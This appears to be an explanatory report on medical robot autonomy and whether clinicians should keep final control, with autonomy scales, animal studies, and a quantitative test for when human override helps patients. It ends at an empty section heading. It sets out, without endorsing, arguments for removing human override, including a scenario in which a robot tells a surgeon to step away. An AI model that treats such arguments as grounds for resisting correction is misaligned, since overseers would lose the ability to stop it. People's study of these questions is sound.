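# Would autonomous medical robots be safer without a human in final control?

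## Medical robots and what it means to control one

A medical robot is a machine that acts physically on a patient, for example by cutting tissue, placing stitches, injecting a drug or delivering an electric shock. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the sale of medical devices, cleared the first surgical robot in 1993. Most surgical robots since then copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. Engineers are now building robots that plan and carry out parts of an operation themselves. Most proposals for these robots include a clinician who can stop or overrule them.

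Some people argue that once a robot makes fewer mistakes than the clinician watching it, the clinician's power to intervene will harm more patients than it saves. In *Medical robotics*, an editorial on the regulation and ethics of these machines, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) asked whether people should trust fully autonomous robots if the robots prove better than humans, but left the question open. Any answer depends on what "control" means, since the word covers several things that can exist without one another.

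*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) divides healthcare robots into surgical robots, assistive robots such as exoskeletons, and service robots that dispense medicines or disinfect rooms. In this report, a medical robot must treat a patient's body, which excludes disinfecting robots and diagnostic software. A machine that aims radiation at a tumour counts because the beam destroys tissue, even though no instrument enters the body.

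### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much of a task the robot plans and carries out itself. Engineers already had a numbered scale for self-driving cars when Yang and colleagues proposed a six-level one for medicine. The table below uses Yang and colleagues' definitions. The example for Level 0 comes from Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, and the ratings of the commercial robots at Levels 2 and 3 come from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

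| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the operator's commands | The da Vinci system, which a surgeon works from a console |
| 1: robot assistance | The human steers continuously; the robot guides or steadies the movement | Leg devices that help the wearer balance |
| 2: task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot performs it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
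| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan; the human chooses or approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises | None among the robots Lee and colleagues reviewed |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation and needs no human | None |

Yang and colleagues compared a Level 4 robot to a surgical resident, who operates while a senior surgeon watches. In 2017, they considered a Level 5 robot science fiction.

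The levels are less exact than they look. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1 because they reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot. They rate a bone-milling robot at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, classes robotic bone milling as Level 4. In both accounts, the surgeon approves a plan made before the operation, then watches while the robot removes the bone. They differ on which of those facts should determine the level.

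A more detailed scheme avoids this disagreement by splitting autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. It comes from a technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022) describe in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. A single number could not show that a milling robot such as the TSolution One generates and executes a plan, while the surgeon does the selecting and both of them monitor the result.

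### Robots on the US market

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's records to find out how much autonomy the robots in use have. They screened 37,981 records from the agency's 2015 to 2023 clearance decisions and its register of device models. After reading 6,445 reports in full, they identified 49 distinct surgical robots. Forty-two of these (86%) were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously. Four (8%) were at Level 2 and three (6%) were at Level 3, the highest level found.

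The three robots at Level 3 are TSolution One, a machine that positions the needle for prostate biopsies, and a machine that harvests hair follicles for transplant. None of them sews or dissects a soft organ. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three of these.

One researcher did the screening behind these percentages, relying partly on manufacturers' websites. Each model counts once, so a rare machine carries as much weight as the da Vinci, which has more than 10,000 units in hospitals. Lee and colleagues also included only robots whose instruments enter the body, which excluded those that deliver radiation. Saeidi and colleagues regarded one of those, the CyberKnife, as the most advanced autonomous system of its day, so the review probably understates how much autonomy hospitals already accept. There seems to be no newer count, as *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic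 Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still relies on the 86% and the 6%.

The FDA's terminology has lagged behind its decisions. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every system it has cleared requires the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits the da Vinci, but it poorly describes a robot that mills a thigh bone by itself.

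### Autonomy and final control

Final control is the authority whose decision stands when human and robot disagree. A robot can do all of the work and still halt when a surgeon presses a button, so more autonomy need not mean less human control, though people often assume it does. Under Lee and colleagues' definition of Level 5, the surgeon may still intervene, and the robot counts as fully autonomous because it never needs the help. According to ESCRS's *The Robotic Revolution in Cataract Surgery*, Jean-Pierre Hubschman, a co-founder of the cataract-robot company Horizon Surgical Systems, described his firm's platform similarly at a congress in 2023, saying that it performs every step autonomously under human supervision.

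A device with no autonomy can also be impossible to stop. A doctor aims a spring-loaded biopsy needle and pulls the trigger, but the needle then fires in a fraction of a second and nobody can stop it.

So it helps to forget the levels for a moment and list what people can actually do to a medical robot. There are six distinct powers:

- choosing the goal, such as deciding that a patient's gallbladder should come out;
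- approving the plan, for instance by picking one of several stitching patterns;
- steering, which means guiding the instruments during the treatment, either continuously or with an occasional correction;
- stopping, which halts the robot and leaves the task unfinished;
- taking over, which means completing the task in the robot's place;
- withdrawing the device from use, in one hospital or everywhere.

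An override is a human act that stops the robot or replaces its action during treatment. Without final control, people could no longer stop the robot, take over from it, or steer it to correct an action in the middle of a task. They would still choose its goal, and they could still withdraw it from use. For example, a hospital that forbids its surgeons to interrupt a robot could retire it after a month of poor results.

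Approving the plan is a borderline case. A surgeon who rejects a plan overrules the robot, but does so before the first cut, with time to think and no risk yet to the patient. Someone could consistently want surgeons to keep that veto but lose the power to stop the robot during the operation. Level 5, as Lee and colleagues define it, is the reverse, since the robot needs no approval for its plan but the surgeon may still step in. A fully autonomous robot in their sense is therefore different from a robot without human override, and evidence that one is safe does little to show that the other is.

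Taking over from a robot also requires more than stopping it, since anyone in the room can press a button but finishing an operation takes a surgeon with the necessary skill and instruments. Stopping protects the patient only if the robot has a safe state, a condition in which the stop itself does no harm. Surgery has few safe states once an artery is open. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch give a surgical robot that powers down mid-operation as an example of how such machines can injure or kill.

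### What autonomous robots have done so far

Bone holds its shape, so a plan drawn from a scan is still usable on the day of the operation, but soft tissue stretches, swells and moves as the patient breathes. That is why the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) attracted so much attention when Saeidi and colleagues used it in keyhole surgery on living pigs to sew together two ends of bowel, a procedure called anastomosis.

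STAR has two robotic arms, one holding a motorised suturing tool and the other a camera that follows markers on the tissue. The software waits for a pause in the animal's breathing, maps the bowel in three dimensions and draws up stitching plans. A human operator picks one. The robot then places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight and maps the bowel again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the system prompts the operator to start a new plan. When a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the robot's position slightly and repeats the stitch.

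Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel. The robot placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. It needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments. It also spaced its stitches more evenly than either group. However, it took 55 minutes, while surgeons using the da Vinci took 32.

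For the live pigs, the team gave the operator more to do, including fine-tuning the robot's position before the first stitch and approving the firing of the needle. Across four pigs, STAR placed 86 stitches, of which 29 needed adjustment by hand, so 66% were right first time. For comparison, a surgeon operated on a fifth pig, got 57% of 21 stitches right first time and finished in 26 minutes, while the robot averaged 62 minutes. After a week, the wounds had healed about equally well. When the team put the joined bowels under pressure, two of the robot's four joins gave way, at 0.23 and 0.12 pounds per square inch. The other two and the surgeon's held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure tested. Because the surgeon operated on only one pig, the difference could easily be chance.

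The claims in the publicity were stronger than those in the paper. Healthcare in Europe's *STAR robotic surgery* quotes the senior author, Axel Krieger, as saying that in the four animals the robot "produced significantly better results than humans", but the statistically significant advantages in the paper come from the tests on artificial bowel.

Krieger also helped develop *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used a da Vinci robot without a surgeon at the console to perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. In 17 steps, the robot had to grasp the gallbladder, place clips on the duct and the artery, and cut between the clips. SRT-H learned from recordings of people doing the task, whereas STAR had depended on markers and hand-written rules.

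Its software has two layers. Every three seconds, a planner uses the latest camera images to issue an instruction in ordinary English, either the next step ("grab gallbladder") or a correction ("move right arm to the right"). A second network turns that instruction into roughly two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the training recordings at about 17 hours on 34 organs. In some of them, the demonstrators missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers on purpose and then showed how to recover, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025).

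That part of the training matters because errors compound over a long procedure. Suppose a robot gets each step right 97% of the time and can't retry a failed step. It will complete 17 steps with probability 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. A robot with the same error rate on each attempt can do far better if it notices a missed grasp and tries again.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight test organs, none of which had been used in its training, and recovered from its own errors. Humans still loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter, which a nurse normally does. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and eight successes are too few to estimate precisely how often such a robot would fail.

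Kim and colleagues report that no human intervened in these runs, although the design allows it. SRT-H responds to spoken corrections, as Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes, and its developers write on the project page that autonomous systems should stay easy to interrupt and guide. The lack of intervention on eight organs is some evidence that the robot is capable, but the experiment could not test how it would perform if it needed an override and none was available.

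A year later, in July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported two gallbladder removals in pigs using humanoid robots (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Surgeons steered the robots remotely, which puts these operations at Level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, below a hair-transplant machine. Each robot was five feet tall and held ordinary keyhole instruments through adapters. One humanoid worked with a human assistant in the first operation, and two humanoids worked side by side in the second. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the procedures took much longer than they do with existing surgical systems. The humanoids' appeal is their size and cost. Each weighs 60 pounds,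 compared with about 1,800 for a specialised system.

### Autonomous steps in living patients

Some robots already act on patients by themselves, in procedures where the surgeon can set the plan beforehand. *Surgery 4.0* describes laser eye surgery in which the surgeon chooses the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Bone milling and radiosurgery, which destroys a target in the brain with focused radiation, work the same way, and a clinician supervises all three procedures.

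Soft-tissue surgery has moved more slowly. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a May 2026 review, lists STAR and SRT-H as its examples of autonomous surgery, and both were tested on pigs. In August, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still presented STAR as the most advanced preclinical example. The title of Nordqvist (2026), published that September, sums up the situation in hospitals: *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

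The nearest thing to an exception is in eye surgery. In October 2025 the surgeon Uday Devgan used Polaris, the robot built by Hubschman's company Horizon, to remove cataracts from ten patients. The first procedure took place in El Salvador, according to Ophthalmology Management's *Horizon Completes World’s First Robotics-Assisted Cataract Surgery*. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports no adverse events and describes the surgeon controlling the instruments inside the eye from a cockpit in the operating room. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* adds that Devgan fully controlled the robot in only five of the ten operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. Krader does not specify which steps the robot performed under supervision, and ten operations with no comparison group can show only that the procedure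 is feasible.

Polaris remains an investigational device without FDA approval, Devgan writes in CataractCoach's *2745* (2025), and he insists that the surgeon still makes the decisions and leads the case. By June 2026 Horizon had given the robot a second arm that works inside the eye, and better image analysis had made more automation possible. Devgan told Krader he was certain that an autonomous robot would outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons within his own career. He also expects a surgeon to supervise every case, perhaps from thousands of miles away. If both predictions come true, nearly every supervisor will be worse at the operation than the robot they can stop.

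## The argument for removing the human, premise by premise

A supervisor who operates less well than the robot can still protect the patient, much as a poor driver in the passenger seat may notice a cyclist whom a good driver has missed. The case against override therefore has to show more than that the robot is better. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The robot makes fewer errors than the clinician.
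2. A clinician who can override the robot will sometimes stop sound actions.
3. The clinician catches too few of the robot's errors to make up for these needless interventions.
4. Final control should belong to whoever makes patients safest by holding it.

The conclusion is that the clinician should not hold final control.

Gallbladder removal illustrates premises 2 and 3. One of the worst mistakes a robot could make in this operation is to cut the main bile duct instead of the small duct that drains the gallbladder. Premise 2 covers the case where the robot has found the right duct, but the surgeon sees a clip going on at an odd angle and stops the robot. The patient then spends longer under anaesthetic for no benefit. Premise 3 covers the case where the robot has picked the wrong duct and the surgeon doesn't notice, perhaps because they would have misread the anatomy too.

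Evidence could confirm or refute the first three premises. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and people can accept all the facts and still reject it, for example because they think a person must be accountable for what happens on the operating table.

### Why overriding a better robot looks hard to defend

Hodson (2017), in *Machine Learning and Medical Education*, imagined an autonomous robot making an unorthodox move during an operation. When the surgeon reaches for the controls, the robot tells them to step away, because data from every robotic operation that year support its approach. Hodson thought surgeons could claim authority over robots as long as surgeons programmed them. But robots that learn for themselves, and share data faster than surgeons can publish or teach, might surpass human knowledge of surgery. Hodson considered it "difficult to defend" a surgeon's intervention that relied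 on intuition against a mass of data.

The scenario doesn't say whether an unorthodox move is a technique the robots have discovered or the first sign of a fault. The surgeon would badly want to know which it is, and might not be able to tell by watching.

Hodson also stated the argument's conclusion almost word for word, writing that defenders of autonomous robots could claim patients are "safer without human decision-makers in ultimate control". Hodson did not make that claim, and worried mostly about training. Robots would take over the operations on which young surgeons learn, so the people supervising the robots might lack the skill to rescue a patient or challenge a robot's plan. Hodson wanted surgeons to train in virtual reality so that robotic surgery could keep its "human safety catch".

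Millar and Kerr (2016) give the fullest philosophical version of this argument in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*. They call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it performs a well-defined set of tasks better, on average, than the average human expert. This definition includes premise 1. They then apply the principle of evidence-based medicine, that doctors should choose whatever the best evidence supports, to the choice of who decides. By this reasoning, if the evidence supports relying on the robot, letting a human overrule it is like giving a patient the less effective of two drugs.

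Millar and Kerr set aside plain malfunctions, such as when IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson treated Toronto as an American city. They focus on disagreements between a human expert and an expert robot when both have reasons and nobody has time to compare them. The human will sometimes be right, which Millar and Kerr attribute to "moral luck". They argue that nobody can tell beforehand which cases those will be, so the only guide is the robot's better record. They conclude that overriding an expert robot is, other things being equal, "ethically problematic", even if it occasionally saves someone.

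Their examples are medical diagnosis and driverless cars, not surgical robots. They also don't take the argument's final step, and their closing pages leave open how people might keep some control over expert robots and why that might be a good thing.

### Pressure to remove the supervisor

Clinicians could also lose final control without anyone deciding that they should. Fox, a researcher at the University of Oxford, illustrated this possibility in the magazine *ERCIM News* with MATE, a program that helped the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London assess risks, select tests and choose treatments. The team made every decision, but Fox pointed out that the program could make any of them alone with little more than a "flick of a switch".

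Meetings of cancer specialists are expensive, and Fox expected that if evidence showed the software to be safe by itself, pressure to run it without supervision would grow. Fox compared this with automatic landing, which once seemed outrageous and which airline passengers now take for granted. Fox asked whether hospitals should run such systems unsupervised, but did not recommend it. One condition Fox proposed was that users must be able to change a system's assumptions and goals, which is a form of human control.

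If a treatment-planning program fails on a difficult case, the patient can wait for a doctor, but a surgical robot that fails mid-operation may have no safe way to stop. The hospital would still need a surgeon nearby unless the robot could handle every complication.

The law could add to the pressure. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that US malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use diagnostic software once it is demonstrably better than they are. A doctor who then overrules the software takes a "terrible malpractice risk", because a harmed patient can point to the better advice the doctor rejected. Insurers would discourage doctors from overruling the software, and hospitals would save money by employing fewer specialists who might overrule it.

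Kerr, who wrote the chapter with Millar, also co-wrote this article, but its tone is alarmed. Froomkin and colleagues want lawmakers or courts to require meaningful review by a physician, even though they accept that this will be expensive and may mean worse outcomes for some patients. They write mainly about diagnosis. They expected software to take over treatment too, but further in the future, and thought this would increase the dangers.

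### Defenders of replacement

The writers who come closest to supporting removing the human have mostly written about software. According to Dworkin's review, *Dr AI will see you now* (2025), the health informatics researcher Charlotte Blease concludes in her book *Dr Bot* (2025) that AI can and should replace doctors, at least in primary care. Blease mainly criticises doctors for bias, inconsistency and missed signs. Halloran (2025) points out in *Will AI replace doctors?* that the book offers no alternative to doctors for surgery, anaesthesia or physical examination. Both reviewers are physicians hostile to the book, but even by their account Blease did not argue for unsupervised surgical robots.

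Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue more directly against human oversight in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They say that AI alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI in "cognitive medical functions". They name five such functions: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. When AI is consistently better than humans at a task, they argue, people who stay involved to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. These claims are premises 1 to 3 applied to software.

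Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out evidence for removing the human. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. The essay's claim that human checking makes things worse rests partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined humans with AI.

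The insulin trial is the most relevant of these to a medical robot, because the software's decisions changed what went into patients' bodies. But a slightly wrong dose can usually be corrected the next day, unlike a surgical cut. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and they exclude procedures such as surgery and colonoscopy because current robots cannot perform them autonomously. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

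The authors call their conclusion "unsettling", according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The American Medical Association rejects it. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may well be right about what patients want today, but that doesn't address the claim that the physician makes the care worse.

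For surgical robots, Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues come closest to a defence in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?* (2023). They consider why patients might refuse a future robot that could replace a human surgeon. They answer the fear that it might act unpredictably by arguing that humans are unpredictable too, and that the robot's better reasoning would make it "arguably safer". If robots proved statistically better than surgeons at handling unexpected complications, a hospital could still keep a surgeon on standby, but Patuzzo and colleagues regard the wish for one as emotional and psychological rather than strictly logical.

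That comes close to the full conclusion, but they infer the robot's superiority from its expected reasoning ability and give no error rates. They end by asking that new technology not diminish doctors' decision-making power, and they call human oversight an important consideration while robots are spreading. A surgeon who could not stop the robot would have lost much of that power.

The full conclusion does appear in fiction, as a warning. Viganò and Sempreboni (2018), in *Gnirut*, outlined a television episode in which a child learns that the law no longer lets humans become pilots or surgeons, "to protect us". None of these writers defends all four premises and the conclusion for a robot that acts on a patient's body. Anyone assessing the argument has to put it together from partial arguments, most of which were made about diagnosis.

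### A test for human override

The first three premises concern quantities, so a little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Suppose a robot makes a large number of decisions while a clinician watches, and define:

- *p*, the share of the robot's decisions that are errors;
- *s*, the share of those errors that the clinician catches;
- *f*, the share of sound actions that the clinician needlessly stops or replaces;
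- *G*, the harm that an average catch averts;
- *L*, the harm that an average needless intervention causes.

Errors that the clinician catches make up a fraction *p·s* of all decisions, and each catch averts harm *G*. Sound actions make up a fraction 1 − *p*. The clinician interferes with a fraction *f* of these and causes harm *L* each time. In the remaining cases, the clinician either misses an error or leaves a sound action alone, and the patient fares just as they would have if nobody could intervene. Those cases cancel out. Override therefore makes patients safer only if

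*p·s·G* > (1 − *p*)·*f·L*

Premise 1 concerns *p*, since a robot can beat a good clinician only if its error rate is low. Premise 2 is that *f* is above zero and that *L* is a real loss. Premise 3 concerns *s* and *G*, and as a whole it is true when the right-hand side is larger than the left. Premise 4, which has no symbol, is the moral step from "override makes patients less safe" to "so the clinician should not have it".

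Froomkin and colleagues made the same comparison for diagnosis, in words. Some patients suffer because a doctor overrules a correct machine. Those who suffer because a doctor fails to overrule a wrong one are no worse off than they would have been with the machine alone. Froomkin and colleagues added that overrides that help the patient should become rarer as the machine becomes more accurate.

*G* is the net harm averted, counting everything that follows the intervention. A surgeon who stops the robot before it cuts the wrong duct, but then damages the duct while finishing by hand, has averted very little harm. *G* therefore depends partly on the surgeon's own skill.

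The catch rate *s* depends on several things going right in turn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what effective error detection needs: errors that people can detect, an overseer able to spot them and an intervention that works. For example, if 90% of a robot's errors are visible before they do harm, and the surgeon notices 80% of those and reacts in time to 83% of the ones noticed, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83, or about 60%. The rate is zero for a spring-loaded biopsy needle, which fires too fast for the surgeon to intervene.

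### A worked example

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Its supervisor catches 60% of the errors and needlessly interrupts 2% of the sound actions. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on an autonomous surgical robot.

The robot makes 100 errors, and the supervisor catches 60 of them. It also takes 9,900 sound actions, and the supervisor interrupts 198 of them. If a catch averts as much harm as a needless intervention causes (*G* = *L*), override does net harm, because 198 is more than 60. If a catch averts ten times as much (*G* = 10*L*), override does net good, because the 60 catches avert as much harm as 600 needless interventions would cause.

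The table repeats the calculation for two other error rates, with the same supervisor. The last two columns give harm in units of *L*, so +402 means override prevents as much harm as 402 needless interventions would cause.

| Robot's error rate | Errors caught | Needless interventions | Net benefit if *G* = *L* | Net benefit if *G* = 10*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 240 | 192 | +48 | +2,208 |
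| 1% | 60 | 198 | −138 | +402 |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 200 | −194 | −140 |

As the robot improves, the number of errors the human catches falls towards zero, while the number of needless interventions hardly changes. When the robot's error rate is 0.1%, human override does net harm even if each catch prevents as much harm as ten needless interventions cause.

The break-even point is the error rate at which the two sides of the inequality are equal:

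*p* = *f·L* / (*f·L* + *s·G*)

With these inputs, the break-even rate is about 3.2% if *G* = *L* and about 0.33% if *G* = 10*L*. Below that rate, the supervisor does more harm than good. A software update could move a robot from one side of the break-even rate to the other without anyone in the operating room doing anything differently.

Override can make patients safer even when most interventions are needless. At an error rate of 1%, 198 of the supervisor's 258 interventions (77%) are needless, but together the 258 still make patients safer if *G* = 10*L*. A hospital that judged override only by the share of needless interventions might wrongly conclude that its surgeons should leave the robot alone.

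The same reasoning applies to a single decision by one surgeon. Stopping the robot is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% when a missed error and a needless stop are equally harmful, but only 9% when a missed error is ten times as bad. In the second case, stopping the robot can be worthwhile even if the surgeon thinks it is probably right.

### Why a better robot is not enough

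The clinician's own error rate does not appear in the inequality, although it can influence *s*, *f* and *G*. Premise 1 compares the robot with a clinician doing the same job, whereas the test compares the robot working alone with the robot under supervision.

Millar and Kerr infer the second comparison from the first, and the inference holds for one kind of supervisor. They mention a robot that gets nine cases in ten right and a human who gets seven. If the two err independently and the human imposes their own decision whenever they disagree, then in 100 cases the human will correct 7 of the robot's 10 errors and spoil 27 of its 90 sound decisions. If *h* is the human's own error rate, this supervisor's catch rate is 1 − *h* and their needless-intervention rate is *h*. With *G* = *L*, the inequality then reduces to *p* > *h*. Override therefore helps only if the robot errs more often than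 the human, so premise 1 is enough to decide the question for this supervisor.

Surgeons watching a robot are unlikely to behave that way. They step in when something looks wrong, rather than planning every stitch and insisting on their own version. If a surgeon who would err in 5% of decisions supervises a robot that errs in 4%, Premise 1 is true. But if the surgeon catches 60% of the robot's errors and interrupts 2% of its sound actions, the first row of the table applies and override does net good even when *G* = *L*.

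A surgeon's alarm is evidence that the robot is wrong, and its value can be measured, which weakens the claim that a successful override is only luck. With the illustrative inputs, the surgeon is 30 times as likely to intervene when the robot is wrong as when it is right. Given an intervention, the chance that the robot's decision is an error rises from 1% to 23% (60/258). Applying evidence-based medicine consistently would mean examining the record of supervised robots as well as the records of robots and surgeons working separately. Millar and Kerr's definition also refers to the *average* human expert, and the surgeon in the room may be better than average.

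Patuzzo and colleagues' point about the standby surgeon has the same gap. Even if robots handle unexpected complications better than surgeons, a surgeon might still rescue some of the patients whom the robot fails, so there can be a logical reason to want one there. That reason disappears only if the surgeon also interferes too often or does too much damage when interfering.

Removing the clinician could make patients safer even if clinicians' alarms are informative. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' view that a human reviewer adds "noise rather than signal" to diagnosis once AI is consistently better. Taken literally, noise would mean that reviewers reject correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so that *s* = *f*, but the critics don't need a claim that strong. At an error rate of 0.1%, our surgeon's alarm multiplies the odds of a robot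 error by 30, but raises the probability to only about 3%. Patients would then be safer if everyone ignored the alarm, unless a missed error is more than 33 times as bad as a needless intervention.

### Where the answer could change

The argument draws much of its force from the table's assumption that the supervisor stays the same while the robot improves. If the robot's errors and the supervisor's needless interventions both fall tenfold, the latter from 2% to 0.2%, the ratio of catches to needless interventions barely changes. At an error rate of 0.1%, the supervisor would then make 6 catches and 20 needless interventions, and override would still do net good with *G* = 10*L*. A surgeon who can see which duct the robot has identified, along with the software's confidence estimate, might interrupt it less often. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists explanations and information about uncertainty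 among the possible prerequisites of effective oversight.

The supervisor could also get worse. If lack of practice cut the catch rate from 60% to 20%, the surgeon who did net good at an error rate of 1% and *G* = 10*L* would barely break even, gaining 200*L* from 20 catches and losing 198*L* to 198 needless interventions. This links Hodson's fear about training to the argument for removing the surgeon. The more operations robots perform, the less useful the remaining supervisors may become, so a hospital could make premise 3 true by the way it organises its work.

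Averages can conceal rare disasters. In the earlier example of a robot that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, let one unit be the harm caused by a needless intervention. If 59 of the 60 catches each prevent one unit of harm, and the other prevents a death that counts as 1,000 units, override prevents 1,059 units and causes 198. Without that one catch, it would prevent only 59 and still cause 198. Whether override prevents more harm than it causes therefore depends on a single decision in 10,000, which a small trial would probably miss. It also depends on how many needless interventions one death is worth, which is a moral judgement even though it is among the factual premises.

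*L* varies more for medical robots than for software. A doctor who wrongly rejects a computer's diagnosis often has time to reconsider. A surgeon who wrongly stops the STAR robot between two stitches may lose only a minute, but stopping a robot while an artery is open could do serious harm. Override can therefore be justified under the inequality at one step of an operation but not at the next.

Humans may also catch errors that no machine has the information to notice. Dworkin, a former anaesthesiologist, recalls an operation that ended with a suture needle missing while secretions blocked the patient's breathing tube. Dworkin could not wake the patient and remove the tube until somebody found the needle. A nurse, angry because the surgeon had been seeing someone else, had angrily torn open a bag of supplies. Dworkin remembered this, guessed that a packet had flown out, and found it with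 the needle in a basin of blood and saline. A robot would lack this kind of knowledge, but one story can't show how often it matters, and finding a lost needle is a different job from overruling a robot's next cut.

The test counts only the robot's current patients. Froomkin and colleagues want to keep doctors involved mainly for the sake of later patients. If software always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer, nobody will collect new evidence on whether radiation works better, and the software will keep learning from the results of its own choices. Doctors who sometimes decide differently produce the missing evidence. A needless intervention in one patient's treatment could therefore help other patients, although Froomkin and colleagues warn that the data are valuable only if the doctors are right reasonably often.

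This consideration is probably weaker for a robot's movements than for its choice of treatment. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that machines can more easily retrain themselves on physical tasks with measurable results, such as grasping an object. A robot can practise tying a knot on artificial tissue, but it needs other evidence to learn whether the patient should have had the operation.

All of this depends on how supervisors behave, and the figures of 60% and 2% may overstate how well they perform. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 surgeons rejected only 39.4% of incorrect AI suggestions about where to cut and accepted only 76.9% of correct ones.

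## What happens when clinicians can overrule a machine

The surgeons in the STITCHES experiment look like poor supervisors under the override inequality. With a catch rate *s* of 39% and a needless-intervention rate *f* of 23%, their veto helps patients only when the software is wrong more than 37% of the time if *G* = *L*, or more than 5.5% if *G* = 10*L*.

Evidence from nineteen surgeons is weak support for premises 2 and 3. Much more research exists on people who can overrule a machine, though almost all of it concerns advice shown on a screen.

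### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did a task separately and together. At least 20 were medical, according to Medical Economics. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results are directly relevant to human override.

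To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in average scores in standard deviations. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, and on two of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Letting a human overrule the AI therefore raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for birds and lowered it by 4 for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better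 when to distrust the machine.

This is the best general evidence for premise 3, since a robot that satisfies premise 1 is like the hotel-review software. But most of these experiments weighted all mistakes equally, which assumes that *G* = *L*. The participants also gave an answer in every case, whereas a surgeon watching a robot steps in only when something looks wrong. And the results varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one task.

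Better AI has not removed the loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone. But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

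Combining people and AI can work well when nobody has a veto. An international team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development pooled the diagnoses of clinicians and language models. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that a clinician and one model together were more accurate than either alone. The team attributes this to people and models making different mistakes, according to analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The result suggests that clinicians often have knowledge the machine lacks, even if they use it badly when they have the final say. However, a surgical robot can't average its next movement with a surgeon's opinion in the middle of a cut.

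### Trials with doctors

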